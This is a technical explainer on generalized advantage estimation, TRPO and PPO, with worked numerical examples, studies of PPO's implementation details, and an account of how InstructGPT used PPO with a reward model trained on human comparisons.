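Write $\hat V(s)$ for the critic's prediction. If one subtracts $\hat V(s_t)$ from the observed return, the critic serves as a baseline, and the gradient estimate stays unbiased however poor the predictions are. Bootstrapping goes further and replaces the later rewards with the critic's prediction for the next state. For a single action, this gives the residual

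$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t).$$

The residual is the change in the predicted return once the action and its immediate reward are known. If the critic is exact, $r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1})$ averages to $Q(s_t,a_t)$, so the residual averages to the advantage. In text generation the action determines the next state, so with an exact critic each residual equals the advantage. The true values of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0 along "Yes definitely" give residuals of 0.4, 0.2 and 0, the same as the advantages in the earlier table.

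The residual excludes the noise from later actions, which no baseline can remove, but it introduces bias. The bias comes from errors in $\hat V(s_{t+1})$, because the next state depends on the action. Errors in $\hat V(s_t)$ add no bias on average, because it acts as a baseline. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) consider bias worse than variance in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. More samples reduce variance, but a biased gradient can lead to a policy that is not even a local optimum, however many samples are used.

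### Generalized advantage estimation

One can also wait for several rewards before using the critic. The estimate that uses $k$ observed rewards is

$$\hat A_t^{(k)} = \sum_{j=t}^{t+k-1} \gamma^{j-t}\, r_j + \gamma^k \hat V(s_{t+k}) - \hat V(s_t).$$

The $k$-step advantage estimate is a discounted sum of residuals, $\delta_t + \gamma\delta_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1}\delta_{t+k-1}$, because each residual adds a prediction that the next one subtracts. As $k$ increases, the estimate includes more noise from later actions and relies less on the critic.

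Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) averages all of these estimates, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 each time $k$ grows by one:

$$\hat A_t = (1-\lambda) \sum_{k \ge 1} \lambda^{k-1} \hat A_t^{(k)}.$$

The factor $1-\lambda$ makes the weights sum to 1. The formula becomes much simpler when written in residuals. The residual $l$ steps ahead appears in every estimate with $k > l$, and the weights of those estimates add up to $(1-\lambda)(\lambda^l + \lambda^{l+1} + \dots) = \lambda^l$. Therefore

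$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

At $\lambda = 0$ only $\delta_t$ remains, so the critic estimates everything after the immediate reward. At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate predictions cancel and leave $G_t - \hat V(s_t)$, the return minus the baseline. Schulman and colleagues credit papers from 1998 and 2009 with the formula. They contributed a more general analysis and used the formula to train neural networks for difficult control problems.

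For example, an episode might have three steps with rewards of 0, 0 and 1 and no discounting, and the critic might predict values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. The value after the last step is 0 because no rewards follow it.

| Step | Reward | Value now | Value next | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |

The advantages are easiest to compute backwards, since $\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda \hat A_{t+1}$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the third step has an advantage of 0.2, the second 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, and the first 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25.

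| λ | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The weighted average gives the same result. For the first action, the estimates with one, two and three rewards are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Wei and colleagues explain that in an episode that ends, the longest estimate gets all the remaining weight. The weights are therefore 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the average is 0.25.

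The final value of 0 is correct only if the episode has actually ended. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) distinguishes termination, such as when a robot falls, from truncation, when the simulation reaches a time limit while the robot is still walking. A truncated episode would have produced more rewards, so its final value should be the critic's prediction instead of 0. The survey calls this the most consequential implementation detail.

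### Bias and variance for different values of λ

The "Is 7 prime?" example shows what happens when the critic is wrong. Suppose the critic has not yet learned that the first token matters, so it predicts 0.4 after both "Yes" and "No", where the true values are 0.8 and 0. Its other predictions are right. The true gradient for the first token is 0.2. The table gives the estimate of this gradient from each possible response.

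| λ | Yes definitely | Yes obviously | No sorry | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.00375 |
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.015 |

At $\lambda = 0$ the policy learns nothing about the first token until the critic improves. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the mean of the gradient estimate is half the true gradient, and its variance is a quarter of its value at $\lambda = 1$. For a single response, the expected squared error is slightly lower at $\lambda = 0.5$ (0.0138) than at $\lambda = 1$ (0.015). With two or more responses, the error is lower at $\lambda = 1$, because averaging reduces the variance but not the bias.

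If the critic were exact, lowering $\lambda$ would cause no bias. The full effect of an action would appear in its own residual, and later residuals would average to zero regardless of the action, so giving them less weight would remove only noise. Schulman and colleagues treat the total undiscounted reward as the real goal and $\gamma$ as a second way to reduce variance, but a $\gamma$ below 1 biases the gradient even with an exact critic, because it gives little weight to effects that arrive more than about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps later. They suggest that this difference explains why the best $\lambda$ in their experiments was much lower than the best $\gamma$.

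A critic could instead predict $Q$, and $\hat Q(s_t,a_t) - \hat V(s_t)$ would then estimate the advantage directly. Schulman and colleagues learned $V$ because a function of the state alone is easier to learn. Learning $V$ also let them choose any point between the two extremes, whereas a learned $Q$ gives only an estimate that depends entirely on the critic.

### Simulated walking

The experiments used MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The two-legged robot had 10 motors, and its state was described by 33 numbers. The policy chose the force at each joint every hundredth of a second. The reward for walking was the forward speed plus a small constant for staying up, minus penalties for effort and hard impacts. The policy and the critic for the 3D robots were separate networks with layers of 100, 50 and 25 units. In a simpler task, cart-pole, the policy had to balance a pole on a moving cart.

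| Task | Runs per setting | Best γ | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 21 | 0.96–0.99 | 0.92–0.99 |
| Two-legged walking | 9 | 0.99–0.995 | 0.96–0.99 |
| Four-legged walking | 5 | 0.995 (only value tried) | 0.96 |
| Standing up | 5 | 0.995 (only value tried) | 0.96 and 1 about equal |

After 1,000 batches of 50,000 steps each, equivalent to 5.8 days of walking, the two-legged robot had a fast, stable gait. The one-step estimate, $\lambda = 0$, performed poorly, which Schulman and colleagues attribute to excessive bias. On four-legged walking and standing up, the critic did better than a baseline that used the average return at each time step and ignored the robot's state.

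The discounting compounds at each step, so with $\lambda$ at 0.96 and $\gamma$ at 0.995, the weight on a residual halves about every 15 steps, or 0.15 seconds of walking. That may suit a walking robot, whose posture soon shows whether a movement was a mistake. In a text of a thousand tokens, the same settings would give the final reward almost no weight in the estimates for the early tokens. Later methods for long responses adapt $\lambda$ to the length.

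The algorithm computes the advantages with the old critic, updates the policy, and then updates the critic. If it updated the critic first and the critic fitted the new batch perfectly, every residual could be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

### Reusing samples

REINFORCE discards each batch after one update, which is wasteful when simulation or text generation is slow. But Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) report in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that repeating the update on the same batch often causes destructively large changes to the policy.

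Reuse requires a way to predict how a new policy would perform from samples that an old policy produced. The starting point is an identity that Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, credit to Kakade and Langford (2002), now called the performance difference lemma. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy and $A^{\text{old}}$ for the advantages under the old policy. Then

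$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t A^{\text{old}}(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

The advantages are those of the old policy, evaluated at actions chosen by the new one. The proof uses the same cancellation as GAE at $\lambda = 1$. Each advantage is the expected value of $r_t + \gamma V^{\text{old}}(s_{t+1}) - V^{\text{old}}(s_t)$. In the discounted sum of these terms along an episode, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the episode's return minus $V^{\text{old}}(s_0)$. The average return under the new policy is $J(\pi)$, and the average of $V^{\text{old}}(s_0)$ is $J(\pi_{\text{old}})$.

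In the running example, suppose the probability of "Yes" rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and nothing else changes. The first token's advantage is 0.4 for "Yes" and −0.4 for "No", so the expected gain is 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.32. The later tokens contribute nothing, because their probabilities have not changed and the old policy's advantages average to zero. The expected reward therefore rises from 0.4 to 0.72, which agrees with direct calculation.

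### The surrogate objective

The lemma is exact but not yet practical, because its average is over episodes from the new policy, and the available samples come from the old one. Importance ratios can correct for the choice of action. For each sampled action, the ratio is

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

and the surrogate objective is

$$L(\theta) = J(\pi_{\text{old}}) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \rho_t\, A^{\text{old}}(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

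Han and Hu point out that the ratio corrects the action probabilities in each state but not how often each state occurs, which still reflects the old policy. A full correction would also multiply by the ratios of all earlier actions, and for long responses that product can vary by several orders of magnitude.

When the new policy equals the old one, every ratio $\rho_t$ is 1 and its gradient is the score, so the gradient of the surrogate is the ordinary policy gradient with the advantage as its multiplier. The two gradients differ only after the first update.

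The "Is 7 prime?" example shows how much the neglected change in states can matter.

| Probability of "Yes" | Probability of "definitely" after "Yes" | Surrogate | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (old policy) | 0.75 (old policy) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.528 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The surrogate is almost exact for the small change. In the last row, where the new policy always produces "Yes obviously", the surrogate shows an improvement even though the expected reward has halved. Choosing "obviously" has an advantage of −0.6, but the surrogate weights it by 0.5, the old policy's probability of reaching the prefix "Yes", while the new policy's probability is 1.

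The surrogate's error at each state is the change in how often the policy visits that state, multiplied by the average advantage of the new policy's actions there. Both factors are zero at the old policy and grow roughly in proportion to the policy change, so halving a small change reduces the error to about a quarter. The surrogate is therefore reliable for small steps, but the formula alone does not determine how small they must be.

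### Trust regions

Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) addresses the size of the step. Schulman and colleagues extended an earlier bound by Kakade and Langford and proved that

$$J(\pi) \ge L(\pi) - C \max_s D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big), \qquad C = \frac{4\gamma \max|A^{\text{old}}|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Both sides are equal at the old policy, so choosing the policy that maximizes the right-hand side never reduces the expected return if the advantages are exact.

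The constant $C$ is far too large for practical use. When $\gamma$ is 0.99 and no advantage is larger than 1, $C$ is 39,600. A divergence of 0.01 in a single state would subtract 396 from the guaranteed return, while no policy change could raise the surrogate by more than 100. Language model training usually sets $\gamma$ to 1, which would make the denominator of $C$ zero.

TRPO still keeps the new policy close to the old one, but drops the guarantee. It maximizes the surrogate subject to a limit on the KL divergence from the old policy, which is the policy that generated the latest batch. The divergence is averaged over the sampled states instead of taken at the worst one. The policies within this limit form the trust region, which moves with the old policy after every batch. The KL penalty in RLHF is different because it measures the distance from the reference model.

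The original TRPO experiments used a divergence limit of 0.01 for every task: a simulated swimmer, a hopping robot, a two-legged walker and cart-pole. TRPO solved all of them. The closest earlier method, the natural policy gradient, uses a fixed penalty on divergence instead of a fixed limit, and it failed to make the hopper or the walker move forward. Schulman and colleagues could only test a limit on the maximum divergence on cart-pole, where learning was somewhat slower than with a limit on the average but results were otherwise similar. Each comparison averaged five runs.

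"Trust Region Policy Optimization" also tests a way to estimate advantages without a critic. Its "vine" variant resets the simulator to a state the robot has already visited, tries several actions from there and compares the results. This gives much less noisy estimates, but it needs many more simulations and a system that can return to an earlier state.

### Clipping in PPO

TRPO has to solve a constrained optimization problem at every update, and it does not work with networks that share parameters between the policy and the critic. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) replaces the constraint with a change to the objective that ordinary gradient ascent can handle:

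$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big].$$

The clip function replaces any ratio below $1-\varepsilon$ or above $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearer limit. The usual $\varepsilon$ in the paper's robot experiments is 0.2, which makes the limits 0.8 and 1.2. The effect depends on the sign of the advantage:

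| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | +1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | none |
| 1.3 | −1 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | lowers the probability |
| 0.7 | +1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | raises the probability |
| 0.7 | −1 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | none |

When the ratio is 1.3, the action is 30% more probable than it was under the old policy. If the advantage is positive, the action was good, and the minimum is the clipped term, 1.2 times the advantage. This term is constant, so the sample does not raise the probability further. If the advantage is negative, the action was bad but has become more probable anyway, perhaps because an update for some other state changed shared parameters. The minimum is then the unclipped term, and its gradient lowers the probability. Without the minimum, clipping would remove the gradient in this case too.

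Clipping reduces the incentive to change a probability, but the probability can still move past the clipping limit. Once a ratio passes 1.2, its own sample stops pushing it upwards, but nothing pulls it back, and updates for other samples can move it further. The limits are also relative, so a token with a probability of 0.5 can gain 0.1, while one with a probability of 0.001 can gain only 0.0002. This difference matters more in large vocabularies than in robotics.

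The complete algorithm repeats five steps:

1. Run the current policy for a fixed number of steps and record each action's probability.
2. Compute the advantages with GAE and keep them fixed.
3. Divide the samples into small batches and take a gradient step on the clipped objective for each one.
4. Go through the samples several more times.
5. Collect new samples with the updated policy.

The robot experiments collected 2,048 steps at a time and made 10 passes over them in minibatches of 64, with $\lambda$ set to 0.95. Each set of 2,048 steps was therefore used for 320 updates, where REINFORCE would have made one. The critic trains alongside the policy by minimizing its squared error. If the two share a network, the objective also includes the critic's error and sometimes a bonus for keeping the policy's choices random enough to explore.

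Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs per task of a million steps each. They rescaled the scores so that a random policy had 0 and the best result had 1. Clipping averaged 0.82 with $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, 0.76 at 0.1, and 0.70 at 0.3. The best settings for a KL penalty averaged 0.74 when the penalty was adjusted during training to reach a target divergence, and 0.72 when it was fixed. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, largely because the trained policy did far worse than a random one on one task.

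PPO had the highest average reward over all of training in 30 of 49 Atari games. ACER, a more complicated method that also reuses old samples, led in 18. Over the last 100 episodes, ACER led in 28 games and PPO in 19, so PPO's main strength on Atari was learning quickly.

### Measurements of gradients and critics

An algorithm can get good results for reasons other than the ones its designers gave. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) tested whether this was true of PPO and TRPO by measuring the quantities in the theory while the algorithms trained simulated robots.

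They first computed an accurate gradient from ten million state-action pairs and compared it with estimates from about 2,000 pairs, the usual number for one iteration. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The estimates were poor, with a similarity that was sometimes zero or negative. The similarity declined as training went on and was lower for the humanoid, the hardest task, but the robots kept improving throughout.

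These two findings can both be true. If an unbiased estimate contains noise ten times as long as the true gradient, its cosine similarity with that gradient is only about 0.1, but over hundreds of updates the noise partly cancels and the small component the updates share adds up. The theory describes only the average direction, and an estimate from 2,000 samples may not come close to it. The effective number of samples is also less than 2,000, because actions from the same episode are not independent. As a robot learns to stay upright longer, the same 2,000 steps contain fewer episodes.

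The critics were inaccurate as well. Their training target was their earlier prediction plus the estimated advantage, and they matched this target closely, even on new data. But their predictions for the two-legged Walker2d robot differed from the actual returns by about 50%. A critic can match its targets and still be wrong because the targets contain its own earlier predictions.

Even so, agents trained with these critics ended with almost ten times the reward of agents trained without a baseline. With 2,000 samples, the critics reduced the noise in the gradient only slightly compared with no baseline, whereas a value function fitted to five million samples reduced it much more. Either a small improvement in each gradient estimate can make a large difference by the end of training, or the critic helps in some way that this measure of noise does not capture. Ilyas and colleagues leave open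 which is true.

The last test compared the surrogate with the true reward. Early in training, changes that raised the surrogate also raised the true reward, but later they often lowered it. Using far more samples largely fixed the problem for TRPO, but PPO's update still often pointed toward lower reward, so sampling noise cannot fully explain PPO's problem. Its steps may have moved the policy outside the region where the surrogate is accurate, or the critic's errors may have distorted the advantages.

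### Effects of implementation details

Much of PPO's success seems to come from parts of the code that are outside the theory. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found nine such additions in OpenAI's standard implementation. For example, the code divides rewards by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the discounted return, normalizes the robot's observations, starts the networks from specially scaled random weights, lowers the learning rate during training, limits the total size of the gradient, and clips changes in the critic's predictions.

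To separate the effects of these additions from those of the algorithms, Engstrom and colleagues trained PPO without them (PPO-M) and TRPO with similar ones (TRPO+). They also trained PPO with the additions but without clipping (PPO-NoClip). Each figure below is an average reward over at least 80 agents.

| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
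| PPO-M | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO+ | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO-NoClip | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

Without the additions, PPO and TRPO perform about equally on Walker2d, at 2,735 and 2,791. The additions raise PPO's result there by 557. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the additions matter more than the choice between the two algorithms. This holds clearly for Walker2d and Hopper. On the humanoid, however, the additions raise PPO's reward by 132, while TRPO+ beats PPO by 224, so the choice of algorithm also matters there and favors TRPO, the older one.

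Clipping itself made less difference than the original comparison suggested. The 95% confidence intervals for PPO with and without clipping overlap on Hopper and Humanoid but not on Walker2d, where clipping is better by 425. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the two versions as performing indistinguishably, which is too strong for Walker2d.

The result seems to contradict the −0.39 that Schulman and colleagues reported without clipping. A likely reason is that the learning rates differed. The 2017 experiment used 0.0003 for every version of the objective. Engstrom and colleagues tuned the settings for each algorithm, and the versions without clipping ended up with learning rates 5 to 7.5 times lower than those with it. Small enough steps apparently keep the policy close to the old one even without clipping. If so, clipping is one way, but not the only way, to make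 larger steps and repeated use of the same samples safer.

Engstrom and colleagues also found that clipping doesn't keep the ratios within their limits, as the largest ratios regularly exceeded $1+\varepsilon$. Every ratio is 1 before the first update on a new batch, so clipping has no effect on that update, and its size depends on the learning rate and the steepness of the objective. The average KL divergence did stay small for PPO with and without the additions. With them, it rose until about halfway through training and then fell, while without them it kept rising.

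Some of the additions, such as scaled rewards, a decaying learning rate and gradient clipping, apply just as well to text, but others, such as normalized observations, have no obvious counterpart in a model that reads tokens. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the implementation as part of the algorithm. Its list of necessary details includes storing each action's log-probability under the policy that generated it, because the importance ratio is wrong if its denominator comes from any other policy.

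## How InstructGPT applied PPO to human feedback

The robots in the PPO experiments learned from a reward formula, such as forward speed minus a penalty for effort. Nobody has such a formula for helpful answers, so the developers of InstructGPT trained a reward model on people's comparisons of answers, then used PPO to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored higher. Researchers at OpenAI, at first with DeepMind, developed this method in four papers between 2017 and 2022.

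### Rewards learned from comparisons

The first paper still dealt with robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues withheld the true reward from the learner. People instead watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the clip in which better things happened. From these choices a network learned to predict a reward for every time step. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the sums of its predictions over the two clips, the probability that a person prefers the first is

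$$P = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \sigma(R_1 - R_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Sums of 1.0 and 0.2, for example, imply that 69% of people would choose the first clip. Chess ratings use the same idea, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win.

Christiano and colleagues then trained the policy on the predicted rewards, using TRPO for the robots and A2C, another actor-critic method, for Atari. They chose policy gradients because the reward model kept changing as new comparisons arrived, and these methods had already worked with changing rewards. With 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as with the true reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect.

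Collecting all the comparisons at the start worked badly. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies. The reward model was trained only on early play, so its predictions were unreliable in the new situations that the improved policy reached. Language models later had the same problem.

### From GPT-2 to InstructGPT

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to the 774-million-parameter language model GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Labelers read four responses and picked the best. The reward model now produced one number for the whole response instead of one for each time step.

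The main addition to the algorithm was the KL penalty inside the reward, an idea from earlier work by Jaques and colleagues. The penalty kept the policy's outputs close to the kind of text on which the reward model was accurate. In some tasks it also had to keep the text coherent, because labelers judged only whether a continuation was positive or vividly descriptive. Runs with the same penalty coefficient $\beta$ could diverge from the original model by very different amounts. Some experiments therefore set a target divergence and adjusted $\beta$ by up to 2% at a time, raising it when the divergence was above the target and lowering it when the divergence was below.

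Labelers preferred the trained model to the original GPT-2 in 88% of comparisons for positive continuations and 86% for descriptive ones, after only 5,000 training comparisons. The results for summaries were harder to interpret. After 60,000 training comparisons, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones, but Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy. On summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers picked the same response as the hired labelers only 46% of the time, while they agreed with one another about 60% of the time. Chance agreement was 25%.

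Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained and monitored their labelers much more closely. They also gave the critic its own network, which started as a copy of the reward model. When the policy and the critic share parameters, the critic's large early updates can damage what the policy learned in pretraining.

Ouyang and colleagues then extended the method from summaries to the wide range of requests that OpenAI's customers submitted. They added a term that keeps training the policy on ordinary text, and they collected rankings of several responses instead of single choices. The main PPO settings changed as follows:

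| | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest policy | 774 million | 6.7 billion | 175 billion |
| Discount γ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GAE's λ | software default | 0.95 | not given |
| KL coefficient β | fixed or adjusted | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Responses per batch | 512 or 1,024 | 256 or 512 | 512 |
| Passes over each batch | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Total responses | 2 million | 1 million | 256,000 |

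### Four models in memory

An InstructGPT update needs four models. For the largest version they were:

| Model | Parameters | Trained during PPO? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 175 billion | yes | next-token probabilities |
| Reference model | 175 billion | no | next-token probabilities |
| Reward model | 6 billion | no | one number per response |
| Critic | 6 billion | yes | one number per token |

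The reward model and the critic had 6 billion parameters regardless of the policy's size. The smallest policy had 1.3 billion parameters, so its critic was more than four times as large. Ouyang and colleagues tried reward models with 175 billion parameters, but their training was less stable, which made them a poor starting point for the critic, and using them would have greatly increased the compute PPO needed.

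Smaller groups have looked for ways to fit all four models into memory. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) describes loading one base model and representing the other three as small sets of added weights.

### Training the reward model

Labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so nine responses give 36 comparisons. For each pair, with $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the other, the loss is

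$$-\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big).$$

This is the 2017 model, except that it uses one reward for the whole response instead of a sum of rewards over a clip. If the reward model outputs 1.0 for the preferred response and 0.2 for the other, the loss is 0.37. If the two rewards are swapped, the loss is 1.17, and training pushes them toward the right order.

Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all the pairs of responses together, but the reward model overfitted after a single pass because each response appeared in up to eight separate updates. They fixed this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same update, which also took less compute because the network had to process each response only once.

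The reward model's loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward would leave it unchanged. Before starting PPO, the team shifted the model's outputs so that the labelers' demonstrations had an average reward of 0.

### Token rewards and advantages

An update begins with 512 prompts. The policy generates a response to each, and the software records the probability of every token. The reward model then processes the complete responses, the reference model computes its own probabilities for the same tokens, and the critic predicts the value before each token. Write $\ell_t$ for the log-ratio at token $t$, the log-probability under the policy minus the log-probability under the reference model. The reward for each token is

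$$r_t = -\beta\,\ell_t \quad (t < T), \qquad r_T = R(x,y) - \beta\,\ell_T,$$

where $T$ is the position of the end token.

Suppose a response has three tokens, the reward model outputs 1.0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The next table shows the calculation from log-ratios to advantages, using $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the $\lambda$ value from Stiennon and colleagues.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | End token |
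|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | 0.5 | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| KL term | −0.05 | 0.02 | −0.1 |
| Reward model's output | – | – | 1.0 |
| Token reward | −0.05 | 0.02 | 0.9 |
| Critic's value | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Residual | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| Advantage | 0.254 | 0.215 | 0.1 |

The last two rows use the same GAE calculation as for the robots. For example, the first token has a residual of −0.05 + 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.05 and an advantage of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.215 = 0.254.

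The end token has by far the largest reward but the smallest advantage, because the critic had already predicted 0.8 before it. The second token is less probable under the policy than under the reference model, so its own KL term is a small bonus. Its advantage would still have been higher, at 0.29, without the KL terms and with the same critic values, because its return also includes the end token's later penalty.

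Stiennon and colleagues' $\lambda$ gives the last residual a weight of about 0.09 for the first token of a 48-token summary. With the same $\lambda$, the weight would be almost zero in InstructGPT's longest responses, which could be up to 1,000 tokens long.

### Updating the policy and the critic

The software splits the 512 responses at random into eight minibatches of 64, takes one gradient step on each with PPO's clipping limit $\varepsilon$ set to 0.2, and then discards the batch. Training takes about 500 batches, or 4,000 gradient steps, and covers each of the 31,000 prompts about eight times.

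The importance ratio in the clipped objective is easy to confuse with the log-ratio in the reward. The importance ratio returns to 1 at the start of each batch, while the log-ratio can grow throughout training because the reference model is frozen. In the example, the first token's log-ratio of 0.5 means that the token is already about 1.65 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model, but its importance ratio is still 1 in the first minibatch. If earlier minibatches had raised the token's probability by 25%, the importance ratio would be 1.25, and clipping would remove the token's gradient because its advantage is positive.

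The critic trains on the same responses. The returns in the example are 0.87, 0.92 and 0.9, all above the critic's values, so training would raise all three predictions.

Early versions of InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. To reduce this loss, Ouyang and colleagues added the log-probability of text from GPT-3's training data to the objective:

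$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big] + 27.8\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big].$$

The gradient of the last term is the score of existing text multiplied by a constant. It uses no reward or critic, and it makes every passage $z$ more probable regardless of quality. Training used eight times as many of these passages as sampled responses. Adding the term hardly changed labelers' preferences, but it made most of the drops in performance on public tests much smaller.

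### Differences between text and robot control

The algorithm is nearly the same as the one for walking robots, but the problem is different in several ways that affect the advantage.

In text generation, the next state is the old text with one more token. If the reward model is fixed, all the variation in return after a given prefix therefore comes from the policy's later choices. A robot's next state, by contrast, depends on physics, and outside a simulator also on friction and sensor noise that nobody can predict exactly.

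GPT-2 chooses from 50,257 tokens at each step, so even Ziegler and colleagues' 24-token continuations allow more than $10^{112}$ possibilities. A randomly initialized policy would produce gibberish, and the reward model would have nothing useful to compare. By contrast, the two-legged robot controls 10 motors, and small random changes to their forces often make its walking slightly better or worse.

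Language models avoid this problem because they start from a good policy. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning have already put nearly all the probability on sensible tokens, so PPO mostly has to choose among plausible responses. But a bad update can destroy a valuable model, a risk that is much smaller for a robot policy because it starts with almost no useful behavior. This risk explains several additions in the OpenAI papers, such as the separate critic, the KL penalty and the pretraining term.

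Rewards are also much sparser in text. The walking robot received a reward every hundredth of a second, and even Christiano and colleagues' learned reward had a value for every time step. InstructGPT's reward model scored only the finished response. The KL terms apply at every token, but they don't measure whether people will like the answer. The critic therefore has to learn from final rewards alone to predict which partial responses are likely to score well.

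Discounting is unnecessary because every response ends, and it would also be harmful. With the $\gamma$ of 0.995 that Christiano and colleagues used for robots, the final reward would be discounted to 79% of its value at the first token of a 48-token summary, but to less than 1% at the first token of a 1,000-token answer. A policy with positive rewards could then increase its discounted return by stopping sooner.

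### Tests of human preference

Stiennon and colleagues had labelers compare their models' summaries of Reddit posts with summaries written by the original posters. The labelers preferred the summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback 61% of the time, and those from a supervised model ten times as large 43% of the time. The PPO models wrote longer summaries, which could account for some of this gain. Correcting for length lowered the preference rate of the 6.7-billion-parameter model by about 5 percentage points, to roughly 65%. Training that model with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days.

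For InstructGPT, about 40 contract labelers wrote demonstrations, ranked responses and judged the final models. The test prompts came from customers whose prompts were not used in training. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. They preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

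Two features of this design could have favored InstructGPT. Most of the prompts came from people already using earlier InstructGPT models, so the team repeated the test with prompts customers had sent to GPT-3. The labelers had also helped define good behavior during training, so a second group who had produced no training data judged the responses too. The results were similar in both checks.

InstructGPT did better than models trained only with supervised fine-tuning, so the reinforcement learning stage helped. But Ouyang and colleagues didn't compare PPO with a simpler policy gradient method, so we can't tell from their results whether PPO's critic or clipping was necessary.

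### Implementation details

Other groups found the method hard to reproduce. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues rebuilt the Reddit summarization experiment with open models and listed more than 20 details that had to be implemented correctly.

Dropout, a common technique, switches off random parts of a network during training, so the same policy assigns a different probability to the same token each time it processes the text. The importance ratios then differ from 1 before any update, and the KL terms become unreliable. Huang and colleagues turned dropout off.

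Some responses reach the length limit without an end token. The reward model is trained to score a response only from its output at that token, so its output for an unfinished response is meaningless. Huang and colleagues gave such responses a fixed reward of −1, which also encouraged the policy to finish in time. With a fixed reward, the reward model's zero point matters, because if typical rewards were around −3, a reward of −1 would encourage unfinished responses.

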